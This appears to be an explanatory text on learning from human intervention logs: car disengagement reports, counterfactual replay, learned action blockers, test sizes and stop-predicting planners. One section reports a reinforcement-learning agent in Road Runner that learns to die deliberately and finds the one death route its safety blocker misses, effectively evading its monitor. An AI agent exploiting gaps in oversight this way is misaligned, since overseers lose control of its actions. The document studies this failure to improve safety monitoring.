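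Fridman and colleagues reported an accuracy of 90.4%, but they tested on equal shares of periods around a disengagement and periods without one. In real driving, disengagements are rare. If all 6,500 disengagements came from the study's 420 hours of Autopilot driving, six seconds around each would make up about 2.6% of that time. If the predictor were wrong on 9.6% of each kind of period, only about one in five of its flags would be correct. It's also unclear which disengagements the 90.4% covers. According to the abstract, they were ones that human annotators had labelled as challenging, but in the body of the paper, all 6,500 count as cases that a human handled better.

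Another remedy is to clean the labels before training, as Saunders and colleagues did in their Atari study.

### The outcome that a stop hides

The log in the example has about 32 justified stops and 13 unneeded ones, but it doesn't show which are which, because once the supervisor steps in, no one can see what the agent's action would have caused. A predictor trained on the log therefore learns to predict both kinds, and a developer can't tell from the log how many accidents the stops prevented.

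What happens after the takeover doesn't settle the question either. Wang and Zhou looked at *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on another vehicle when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The takeovers may still have helped, because braking takes time to have an effect and the automated system might have come even closer. Wang and Zhou accept that their data can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

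Developers can use *counterfactual replay* to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. They rebuild the recorded scene in a simulator, place the car where it was just before the intervention, and let the same version of the driving software continue. Then they check whether the simulated car hits anything, or how close it comes. The replay has to start before the driver's first input, because a replay that starts at the logged disengagement may already include some of the driver's braking.

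*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts in more than 6.1 million miles of driving by Waymo's test cars around Phoenix. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in replays that simulated what the car would have done if the test driver hadn't taken over, so a count of the real contacts alone would have missed most of them.

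A replay's accuracy depends on its assumptions about everyone else on the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, sees the driver brake, and continues across. If the replay removes the braking but keeps the pedestrian's recorded path, it shows a collision that might not have happened, because a real person might have stepped back when the car didn't slow down. Simulating a pedestrian who reacts to the car avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how well the simulator models pedestrians.

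Small errors in a simulation also build up over time. Wang and Zhou tested their braking formula by simulating how the car would move after a takeover. When they used the recorded motion of the vehicle ahead, the typical error in the gap was 0.35 m over one second and 1.34 m over five. When they had to predict that vehicle's motion as well, the five-second error rose to 1.84 m. These tests involved one car following another. A busy junction has many more road users to predict, and an error of a metre or two can change whether the simulated car hits someone.

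The logged signals may not include the hazard. Among the safety-critical takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle was visible in the video but missing, delayed or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A replay built from those signals alone could leave out the vehicle that made the driver brake. If a predictor were trained on the same signals, some takeovers in its training data would appear to happen on an empty road.

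Even an accurate replay covers only the outcomes someone chose to measure. If it checks only for collisions, it will class a takeover made for comfort or out of preference as unneeded. More than half of the interventions that Schwager and colleagues recorded were made for such reasons.

### Records made for a regulator

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to file annual disengagement reports, which people often used to compare the companies. The California Code of Regulations limited the reports to detected failures and takeovers that safety required, and each company had to judge which takeovers qualified. A cautious company might report a takeover that another company would call routine.

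In explaining its 2026 changes, the California DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That description differs from the rule's text. If companies also read the rule differently, their counts would differ even if their cars drove equally well.

Companies have good reasons to want a low disengagement count. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treated the rise in robotaxi developer Nuro's count, from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025, as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi service. Nuro's cars drove 157,561 miles in 2025 and averaged one disengagement per 646 miles. Without the mileage for 2024, the increase doesn't show whether the cars got worse, because Nuro may have driven more.

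A company can lower its disengagement count by improving its cars, but also by testing on easier roads or classing more takeovers as routine. Test drivers who know that each takeover counts against their employer may also wait longer before stepping in, which would be dangerous. An improved disengagement rate, such as Waymo and Zoox reported for 2025, is therefore weak evidence of better driving, though none of this proves that any company manipulated its reports. If a company labels its internal logs with the same classifications, a predictor trained on those logs will also learn the reporting policy.

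California no longer requires disengagement reports. The California DMV (2026) published the reports for December 2024 to November 2025 in February 2026, covering more than 9 million test miles, and these are probably the last full set. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the new regulations, reuses the section number for disengagement reports for a section on hearings. Companies that test with a driver on board must instead report monthly each time the driver took over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

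This duty begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives 28 April 2026 as the date of the new regulations, so the duty should have applied since 26 August. Companies have to report these takeovers whatever outcome their simulations predict, including no crash.

The new reports should contain fewer routine takeovers, but they may also leave out useful ones. If a test driver stops a car that is working normally but is about to make a poor decision, the company may conclude there was no malfunction to report. The regulations also require companies to report when the automated system brakes hard on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The deceleration must exceed 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slow the car by 3 m/s or more. These thresholds leave less room for judgement, but if the driver takes over before the system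 brakes, the event will not be recorded.

### Situations the agent never reached

A log covers only the situations that one agent reached under one form of supervision, and each stop keeps the agent from reaching the situations that would have followed. In the sidewalk log at the beginning, the person stopped the robot as it turned into the driveway, so the log has no entry with the robot halfway up it. A predictor trained on that log has no examples of what a supervisor would do there. It will still output a probability, which may be close to 0 or 1 even when it is completely wrong.

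This matters most when a predictor replaces the supervisor. If the predictor misses one stop, the agent can end up in a situation worse than any in the log, where the predictor is more likely to miss the next stop too. Ross and colleagues described the same kind of compounding error in policies that imitate an expert. Developers can collect some of the missing data in a simulator by starting the agent in bad situations and asking people whether they would stop it.

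Even a large log can cover a narrow range of people and situations. In Wang and Zhou's main analysis, five of the 182 drivers accounted for 75 of the 308 disengagements. The link between looming and takeovers remained when the researchers excluded those five, so the imbalance didn't create the result. Wang and Zhou also tested their model on drivers it hadn't been trained on, which shows that it can work for new people, but not that it works on kinds of roads missing from the data.

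### Stops become rarer as the agent improves

If the supervisor's habits stay the same, the log becomes less reliable as the agent improves. In the next table, the agent from the example improves until only 5 steps in 1,000 are unacceptable. In the last row, the supervisor also becomes less attentive.

| Situation | Unacceptable steps per 1,000 | Time watched | Stops per 1,000 | Share of stops unneeded |
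|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 50 | 70% | 45 | 30% |
| Improved agent | 5 | 70% | 17 | 82% |
| Improved agent, less attention | 5 | 40% | 10 | 82% |

Most stops of the improved agent are unnecessary, because the supervisor still interrupts 2% of the acceptable steps they watch. Collecting 500 justified stops would take about 16,000 steps with the original agent but almost 160,000 with the improved one. A predictor trained only on the improved agent's log would mostly learn to predict unnecessary stops.

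Adding records from earlier versions of an agent gives the predictor more examples, but many of them show faults the agent no longer has. The predictor will probably overestimate how often the supervisor will stop the current version, so a threshold chosen for an earlier version will cause too many false alarms. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the agent's version with every step, testing the predictor on the latest version and choosing a new threshold after each update.

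The last row shows why a falling number of stops is a poor measure of progress. Stops drop from 17 to 10 per 1,000 steps although the agent hasn't changed. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests this could happen in practice, since an agent that rarely fails gives a busy supervisor less reason to watch.

### Logs collected while a predictor is in use

Once a predictor determines which steps a supervisor checks, it also affects the data used to train its next version. Suppose it flags 100 of the original 1,000 steps, including 40 of the 50 unacceptable ones, and the supervisor checks only those 100. The supervisor stops 36 unacceptable steps and about one acceptable step. Every stop in the new log is at a flagged step, so the predictor's recall on this log is 100%, although it missed 10 of the 50 unacceptable steps. If the developers retrain it with unflagged steps labeled as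 approved, the new version will learn that those 10 were acceptable. They should at least record which steps nobody checked.

A blocker leaves the very steps it flags without labels. No human decides whether to stop the action, and no one sees what it would have done. As a result, no one can identify false alarms from the log, and the blocker may keep preventing the same harmless action indefinitely.

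A warning can also change what the supervisor does. Fridman and colleagues installed a screen in a Tesla to show the driver when their network and Autopilot disagreed. A driver who takes over after such a warning may be reacting to the road, the warning or both. If developers add these takeovers to the training data, the predictor may partly learn to predict the effect of its own warnings.

The usual remedy is to have the supervisor also check a random sample of the unflagged steps. If they check 5%, each stop in the sample counts as 20 when the developers estimate how many the predictor missed. In the example, a sample of 45 of the 900 unflagged steps would contain, on average, half an unacceptable step. Finding ten missed stops this way would take about 22,000 steps of operation and 1,000 extra checks.

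## Classifiers that block actions a supervisor would have stopped

A blocker stops flagged actions without asking anyone. It could save more labour than any other use of an intervention log because the supervisor can eventually leave, but then nobody is there to stop the actions it wrongly lets through. The founding study is the 2017 Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues, who wanted agents to learn a game by trial and error without a single catastrophe. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but most of the difficulties they ran into come from the method rather than the networks' size.

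### From a person to a network

A new agent first played a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours while one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The software stored each game state and proposed action, and labeled whether the researcher had blocked the action. The researchers then paused the game and trained a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images, to predict the label from the image and the action. The network then took over the blocking, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

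Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome per game to treat that way.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happens to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The blocker sends "up" instead |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The blocker sends the same action without the shot |
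| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent has to choose again |

All three are *locally avoidable*, meaning that a different action at the last moment still prevents them. The overseer therefore only needed to see that something was about to go wrong, and didn't need to be skilled at the game.

Ideally, the blocker would also learn which safe action the overseer substitutes. Saunders and colleagues avoided this harder problem in Pong and Space Invaders by fixing the substitutes in advance. In Road Runner they used *action pruning*, in which the blocker rejects an action and the agent proposes others until one passes. To make sure that one always does, the blocker never rejects the action with the lowest danger score, even if every possible action is dangerous. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has a guardrail with a similar loop,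 but it ends the task if the agent runs out of attempts. Ending the task is reasonable when the agent is filling in a form, but a game or a car keeps moving after the agent stops choosing actions.

The agent also receives a penalty instead of its normal reward whenever the blocker or the overseer stops it. This trains it to propose fewer catastrophic actions, so the blocker has fewer chances to miss one.

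If the penalty alone taught agents to avoid catastrophes, the blocker would be unnecessary. The researchers tested this with agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in an episode, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them.

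The cause, at least in Pong, was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on other things makes a network lose something it had learned. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting examples of how bad it is. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. It attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode while it was learning. The rate dropped to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. So a blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

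### A threshold that avoids misses

The network scores each action from 0 to 1, and Saunders and colleagues chose a low blocking threshold to avoid missing any catastrophes. The next table shows the possible downside of a low threshold. It uses invented scores for 20,000 labelled observations with 120 catastrophes, about as many as in the Pong experiment.

| Threshold | Catastrophes missed | Safe actions blocked |
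|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1,000 |

Setting the threshold low enough to catch the last catastrophe adds 800 false alarms. The threshold depends entirely on the catastrophe with the lowest score, so a single harmless frame that the overseer blocked by mistake can lower it. It is worse if the overseer lets a catastrophe pass, because that catastrophe is then labeled safe, and the threshold can be too high without any miss showing up in the data.

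At the lowest threshold, the blocker stops 5% of safe actions. If the agent later attempts a catastrophe only once in 100,000 steps, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for every justified block. A supervisor who had to answer that many calls for each real danger would soon stop answering, but a blocker's false alarms don't take up anyone's time. They do affect the agent, which gets the penalty for harmless actions too and learns to avoid them. This does little damage if the agent can complete the task without those actions.

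The threshold has to come from testing, because the scores can't be treated as probabilities. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers gave catastrophic and safe examples equal total weight in training so that the network wouldn't learn to call everything safe. This inflates the scores. If one observation in 166 is a catastrophe, a score of 0.5 from such a network corresponds to a real probability of about 0.6%. If the scores were real probabilities, the threshold could be calculated from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For example, if a miss were 99 times as bad, the blocker should stop anything with at least a 1% chance of being catastrophic.

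Keeping the threshold separate from the network also lets developers change it without retraining. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) applies this to a guard model for AI agents, with one threshold that can be adjusted for users with different tolerances for risk. The model can also refer uncertain actions to the user instead of only allowing or blocking them.

### What the blocker prevented

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a person, and later a blocker, could stop their actions, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

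The aim was zero deaths, but the lower rate still adds up to 1,600 over 16 million frames, compared with 80,000 at the higher rate. That fiftyfold reduction would be a good result for many purposes.

The two perfect results came from easy cases. In Pong, the danger is a fixed area of the screen that the agent has no reason to enter, and 120 examples were enough for the blocker to learn it. That blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the area. In Space Invaders, a player can gain an advantage by shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it, but the agent didn't appear to use this strategy, so blocking it didn't hurt the agent's performance. Road Runner is harder because the agent can die in more varied ways, one of which earns it points.

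### An agent that finds the gaps

An agent that dies at the right moment on level 1 of Road Runner has to repeat part of that level. It can score more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master, so it learns to die on purpose. The first blocker that Saunders and colleagues describe in detail stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent started running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. Positions at the top of the screen look unlike any others, and the blocker apparently didn't classify them as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

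Suppose there are 1,000 ways for an agent to die and the blocker recognizes all but one. If the agent tries them equally often, the blocker misses 0.1% of its attempts. Each blocked attempt brings a penalty, while the one the blocker misses brings extra points. Through trial and error, the agent will gradually come to use only that one, and the blocker will then miss 100% of its attempts, even though the blocker itself hasn't changed. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive the blocker, or even know that it exists.

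This is worse than ordinary distribution shift because the agent's learning selects for situations that the blocker gets wrong. A robot that moves to another city will also meet unfamiliar situations, but nothing selects for those that its predictor gets wrong. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as conducting a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a network misclassifies. The penalty adds to the problem by pushing the agent away from every danger the blocker recognizes, leaving only those it doesn't.

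After the failure, the researchers spent 20 minutes finding and correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames. Retraining the network on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Rechecking every frame would have taken over four hours at the 0.8 seconds per observation that labelling took in Pong. They saved time by looking for frames where the network's prediction differed from the label, though they also reviewed whole episodes.

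A twentyfold improvement for 20 minutes of work is a strong argument for cleaning intervention logs. But the gap may not have closed for good, because an even earlier blocker had failed in a different way and longer training might have exposed yet another failure. The researchers also found the problem only because the agent had died thousands of times, which is acceptable in a video game but not with a real car.

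Their records suggest a way to notice such a failure sooner. Earlier in the run, deaths briefly spiked a few times while the agent's reward fell, as expected from ordinary mistakes. When the agent discovered the trick, deaths and reward rose together. A developer could set an alarm for that combination, but it would go off only after some catastrophes had happened.

### The cost in human labour

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much supervision a blocker needs before it can take over. If a person needs t seconds to judge one observation and has to judge N_all of them, the total time is C = t × N_all. Most observations are safe, and the blocker needs a certain number of catastrophes, N, to learn from. If one turns up in every ρ observations, the person has to judge ρ × N in total, so

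C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

This took little human time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of nonstop watching, or about a year of work for one person, even though the network only had to learn that the paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

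Developers can't make the supervisor much faster, since a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to judge an observation. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it can fall off. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, a person would need nearly 2,800 hours to watch them all.

The best remaining option is to lower ρ by making catastrophes more frequent while the person is watching. In Space Invaders, the agent started on the left, got penalties for shooting the left barrier, and then stayed beyond it, where it couldn't hit any of the barriers. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours of labelling to see enough shots at the other two. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right. They also suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

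They also propose letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in a region where the blocker is already reliable. This shifts the problem to whatever decides when to call the person back, which must never miss a new kind of danger.

### How many tests a blocker needs

Suppose a blocker has caught every catastrophe in a test. Its true miss rate m could still be above zero. If the n catastrophes in the test are independent, the probability of missing none of them is (1 − m)^n. For m = 2.5% and n = 120, this is about 5%. A miss rate higher than that would have produced a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so the test rules it out with 95% confidence. It can't rule out lower ones. In general, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score is

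m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to trained policies, and calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The requirement grows quickly for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives figures of 299 tests for a rate of 1% and about 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, in its case for harmful outputs from AI models.

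The labour formula converts these numbers into the time a person needs to find and label the test catastrophes. The table uses 0.8 seconds per observation.

| Catastrophes tested, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Labelling time at ρ = 166 | Labelling time at ρ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 53 minutes | 22 days |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 299 | 1% | 11 hours | 277 days |
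| 2,995 | 0.1% | 110 hours | 7.6 years |

The first row is there because the examples used to train a blocker can't also be used to test it. If the researchers had held out a fifth of their 120 Pong catastrophes, they would have had only 24 for testing.

Whether a 2.5% miss rate is good enough depends on how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. The trained Pong agent did so about once in 100,000 frames, or 100 times in 10 million frames, so two or three attempts would get through.

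Even these limits are too low if the tests aren't independent. Neighbouring video frames, for example, are nearly identical. If 120 labelled frames came from only 30 separate approaches to the forbidden zone, the effective n is closer to 30, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

Developers can also weaken the test by using it repeatedly. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that they have already tuned a system to pass. Lowering a single threshold until the system just catches every test catastrophe is harmless, because the formula still holds for a threshold set this way. But trying many networks on the same test is a problem, because one may pass by chance. A network that misses 2.5% of catastrophes has about a 5% chance of catching all 120 in a test. If a developer tries twenty such networks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least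 one passes is 63%.

No number of tests is enough if the agent adapts to the blocker, because the formula assumes that future catastrophes will be like those in the test. In the example with 1,000 ways to die, a test on the original agent would correctly put the miss rate near 0.1%, and a larger test would only make that estimate more precise, but after further training the miss rate is 100%. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A more informative test would train an agent in a simulator, with a reward for getting past the blocker, and measure how long it takes to succeed.

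### Agents that plan with a model

Saunders and colleagues hoped that agents with a model of their environment would need less supervision, since such agents can predict a bad outcome without experiencing it. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in two small grid worlds. One had 16 squares, some of them on fire. In the other, Island Navigation, the agent saw an image of an island and had to stay out of the water.

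Their agent first explored at random for 50 episodes to train a network that predicts the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, it planned each move by imagining many random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the one with the highest predicted reward. A person blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, then a blocker trained on those decisions took over. The researchers used the successful episodes to start off an ordinary agent, which learned by trial and error for 1,000 more episodes. The table shows how often agents reached fire or water during training.

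| Training method | 16-square grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 162 | 188 |
| Trial and error, with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model first | 49 | 100 |
| Model first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

Combining planning with a blocker works best, but much of the benefit comes from the planning. In both worlds, an agent that planned first and had no blocker got into trouble less often than one that learned by trial and error with a blocker.

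Prakash and colleagues also found that the planning agent produced better training data. On held-out data from the island, a blocker trained on 1,000 of its steps had 81% precision and 100% recall, compared with 70% and 96% for one trained on 1,000 steps of trial and error. The planning agent's data was probably better because the agent wandered more widely and so showed the person a greater variety of situations.

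The high recall came with many false alarms. With only 750 steps of trial-and-error data, recall was also 100%, but precision was 52% and accuracy 55%. These figures imply that about half the test steps were dangerous and that the blocker stopped nearly nine in ten of the safe ones. The better blocker, with 81% precision, still stopped about one in five safe steps. If only one step in 100 were dangerous, which is more likely in real use, about 5% of its blocks would be justified.

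The agent whose blocker had caught every dangerous move in the test still ended up in the water 22 times. That would be expected if the agent reached situations the test had left out. The environment was also far simpler than any Atari game.

Planning can also help prevent catastrophes that can't be avoided at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simulated puck that must not touch a barrier. In one version, the puck can stop in a single step. In the other, its top speed is 0.025 per step and it can slow down by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. At that speed, a blocker that waits until the next step looks dangerous will act about 12 steps too late.

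Their system uses a learned model to predict where the agent's current policy will take it over the next several steps. Four networks trained on human judgements score each predicted state, and if the danger exceeds a threshold at any point, a planner searches for a safer action. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in both versions. When Xu and colleagues adapted the original blocker to the same tasks, it worked for the puck that stops at once, but not for the slow one or in the three other tasks, which used a robot arm and a four-legged walker. Their own agent also explored differently and received a different penalty, so looking ahead may not explain the whole difference.

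The experiments needed three to five hours of human labelling per task, at about 0.1 seconds a label. To keep ρ low, the researchers started some episodes close to an obstacle and hid the penalty for collisions during this phase, so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon. The resulting system works only if it looks far enough ahead, so someone has to know roughly how early the danger begins.

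### Few recent blockers learn from human stops

Many systems in research from 2025 and 2026 interrupt agents, but few learn from human stops and then replace the human. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check what robots do, describes several methods that learn when someone should intervene and then call for human help. *HELP* (2026) is close to the idea in this section because it trains a predictor on the moments when an operator forced a robot to stop, but a remote operator takes the controls when the predictor flags a problem.

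For software agents, the judgement usually comes from another AI model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) prompts a language model to allow or block a coding agent's commands, and *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a small model to copy a larger one that is given the outcome of each attempt. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead learned from people, and predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether users would let an agent share their data. They trained on 205 people's answers to invented scenarios, which may differ from what the same people would do while an agent was working for them.

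Judging by the labour formula, one reason for this change is that collecting human stops takes a lot of human labour, while researchers can use a language model or a record of outcomes to label thousands of steps overnight.

Some robotics researchers have replaced most human interventions without imitating them. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a network on successful and failed attempts to estimate V, how far a robot arm has got with its task. Their system computes

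R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ γ^i (ε − ΔV_{t−i}),

where ΔV is the progress made in one step, ε is the progress expected, and the factor γ gives older steps less weight. If the arm makes no progress for several steps, R grows, and a second network steers the arm back towards a situation from which earlier attempts had gone well. Unlike the rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to human takeovers, this one reacts to a standstill as well as a setback.

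Across five tasks, human interventions fell from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test episodes for each method, that difference could be due to chance. The system responds only to a lack of progress, so it would not stop an arm that was making progress on its task but about to injure someone. Deng and colleagues accept that a person still has to handle rare and unsafe failures.

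Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the same laboratory's next system in *UniIntervene++*. They argue that fixed rules for intervening stop fitting as the robot learns and its policy changes, so their system keeps updating its estimates of when the robot will do better alone and when it needs one of two automatic helpers. Constant help would make it impossible to measure what the robot can do alone, so the system regularly withholds help for a while and measures the robot's progress. Human intervention fell to 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for a method in which a person makes all the corrections.

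Such savings depend heavily on the baseline. For wiping a whiteboard, that fully supervised method needed human intervention in 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, although the task, type of robot arm and laboratory were the same. The rates may differ because different operators stepped in at different moments. Lin and colleagues also keep a human override outside the learned system, so a person must still be present for the failures that matter most.

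## Predicting a stop several steps ahead in robots and cars

A blocker evaluates one proposed action at a time. If a predictor instead gives the probability of a stop at each of the next several steps, an agent can compare whole plans and follow one that its supervisor would probably not stop.

### Choosing a plan by its chance of a stop

The puck controller of Xu and colleagues looked ahead by predicting future situations and then scoring each one. LaND, the system that Kahn and colleagues built for their sidewalk robot in 2020, skips the middle step. Its network takes the current camera image o_t and a planned sequence of H actions, and outputs H probabilities:

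f(o_t, a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}) = (d̂_t, …, d̂_{t+H−1}).

Each d̂ estimates the probability that the robot's autonomy will be off at that step. Suppose the robot is approaching a driveway on its right and considers three plans, each four steps (two metres) long. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
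| Right, into the driveway | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.25 |
| Left, into the hedge | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The probabilities rise along each row because LaND treats a stop as permanent within a plan. The chance that the person stops the robot at exactly step 3 on the driveway plan is therefore 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The sum is the expected number of steps with the autonomy off, so an early stop adds more to it than a late one. Going straight has the lowest sum here.

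The full planning cost also has a term for where the robot is supposed to go:

C = Σ (d̂_{t+h} + α‖a_{t+h} − g‖²),

where g is the desired heading and α sets its importance. Suppose g is 10° to the right, and the driveway plan turns by exactly that much at every step. With α = 0.001, going straight costs an extra 4 × 0.001 × 10² = 0.4, for a total of 0.50, and is still the best plan. With α = 0.01 it costs 4.10, and the robot turns into the driveway. Kahn and colleagues avoided this trade-off by testing on sidewalks without junctions, where they could set α to 0.

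With α at 0, the robot's only goal was to avoid being stopped. This was enough to make it follow a sidewalk, because it could choose only its heading. A robot that could also choose its speed might avoid every stop by standing still.

### How LaND learned from disengagements

The network first condenses the camera image into a list of numbers, using an image network called MobileNetV2 followed by a few more layers. These numbers become the starting memory of an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. The LSTM reads the planned actions one by one and outputs a probability after each. Since the image enters only at the start, the robot can process it once and reuse the result for every plan it considers.

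Kahn and colleagues trained the network with *cross-entropy*, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. If the network predicts a stop with probability 0.85 and the stop happens, the loss is 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the loss is 1.90. The researchers added these losses over all H steps of each sequence.

They also made two changes to the training data. First, they balanced each batch so that half its sequences ended in a disengagement and half contained none. Disengagements were rare in the log, so the network would otherwise have seen few of them. Balancing makes the predicted probabilities of disengagement too high, as in the blockers of Saunders and colleagues. This matters little when comparing plans by risk alone, but it distorts the trade-off between risk and the desired heading when α is above 0.

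The second change was to pad sequences that would run past a disengagement. If the person stopped the robot one metre after an image was taken, the log contains only about two steps of the robot's own driving after that image. Kahn and colleagues filled the rest of the sequence with random actions from elsewhere in the log and marked those steps as disengaged. Without padding, they would have had to discard the images taken just before a stop, which are the most informative.

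To drive, the robot samples 8,192 plans close to its previous one and shifts its choice towards those with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first action, then takes a new image and plans again.

Kahn and colleagues tested LaND on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the 17.4 km of training data. They compared it with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in a log, and with a reinforcement learning method developed for cars.

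| Method | Average distance between disengagements |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Behavioural cloning | 13.4 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 m |

A third of LaND's runs covered more than 50 m, and one covered over 400 m. Neither of the other methods reached 50 m on any run.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives. All three methods learned from the same log, which mainly recorded robots driving themselves. Behavioural cloning therefore had no expert to copy, although the researchers removed everything within 2 m of a disengagement. They also had to assemble the reinforcement learning method from other people's code, and it was designed to learn from its own driving rather than from a fixed log. The result is good evidence that a log full of failures is more useful for learning what to avoid than what to copy. It doesn't show that LaND would beat behavioural cloning of a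 skilled human driver.

In a further test, LaND drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk and averaged 101.2 m between disengagements. After the researchers trained it on the data from that drive, it averaged 218.3 m. They measured the improvement on the same 1.3 km, so the training data already included those driveways and parked bicycles. There were also only about 13 disengagements before the training and 6 after. If the true rate hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six.

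Planning with a stop predictor also has a weakness that a plain warning system doesn't. Suppose the network wrongly rates one dangerous plan in a thousand as very safe. A random plan would rarely be one of these, but a set of 8,192 plans would contain about eight, and the planner picks from the plans rated safest. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem when their Road Runner agent found the one kind of death that the blocker missed. LaND addresses this by alternating between driving and training, so that the person stops the robot when it follows such a plan and the next version learns from the mistake. This requires a person beside the robot, and at the average speed of the data collection, 87.5 m is less than two minutes of driving.

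An earlier system shows the drawback of predicting failure without considering the agent's plan. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a small drone through a forest and trained a network to predict from the camera images when the drone's vision would be unreliable. The training label was the share of possible flight paths that the vision system correctly classified as clear or blocked, judged against a stereo camera. If the failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get better images. The score applied to the image rather than to any particular movement, so it couldn't indicate which movement would help, and Daftry and colleagues had to design the emergency manoeuvres by hand.

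### Predicting trouble from past disengagements of cars

Most predictors for cars also give a warning and leave the choice of action to someone else. They differ mainly in their definition of trouble.

The most direct approach is to learn from recorded disengagements. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) did this with data from BMW's automated test cars. His training examples were ten-second recordings, some leading up to a disengagement and others from undisturbed driving. He trained a separate classifier for each of three kinds of input and averaged their probabilities.

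| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The car's speed, steering angle, accelerations and turning rate | 78.8% |
| The paths the car planned to take | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| Average of all three | 89.1% |

The three inputs show signs of a problem at different times. Camera images can show a crowded junction several seconds ahead, whereas the car's motion shows sudden braking or swerving just before a disengagement. Planned paths can change seconds before the motion does, so they are more useful than motion for early warning.

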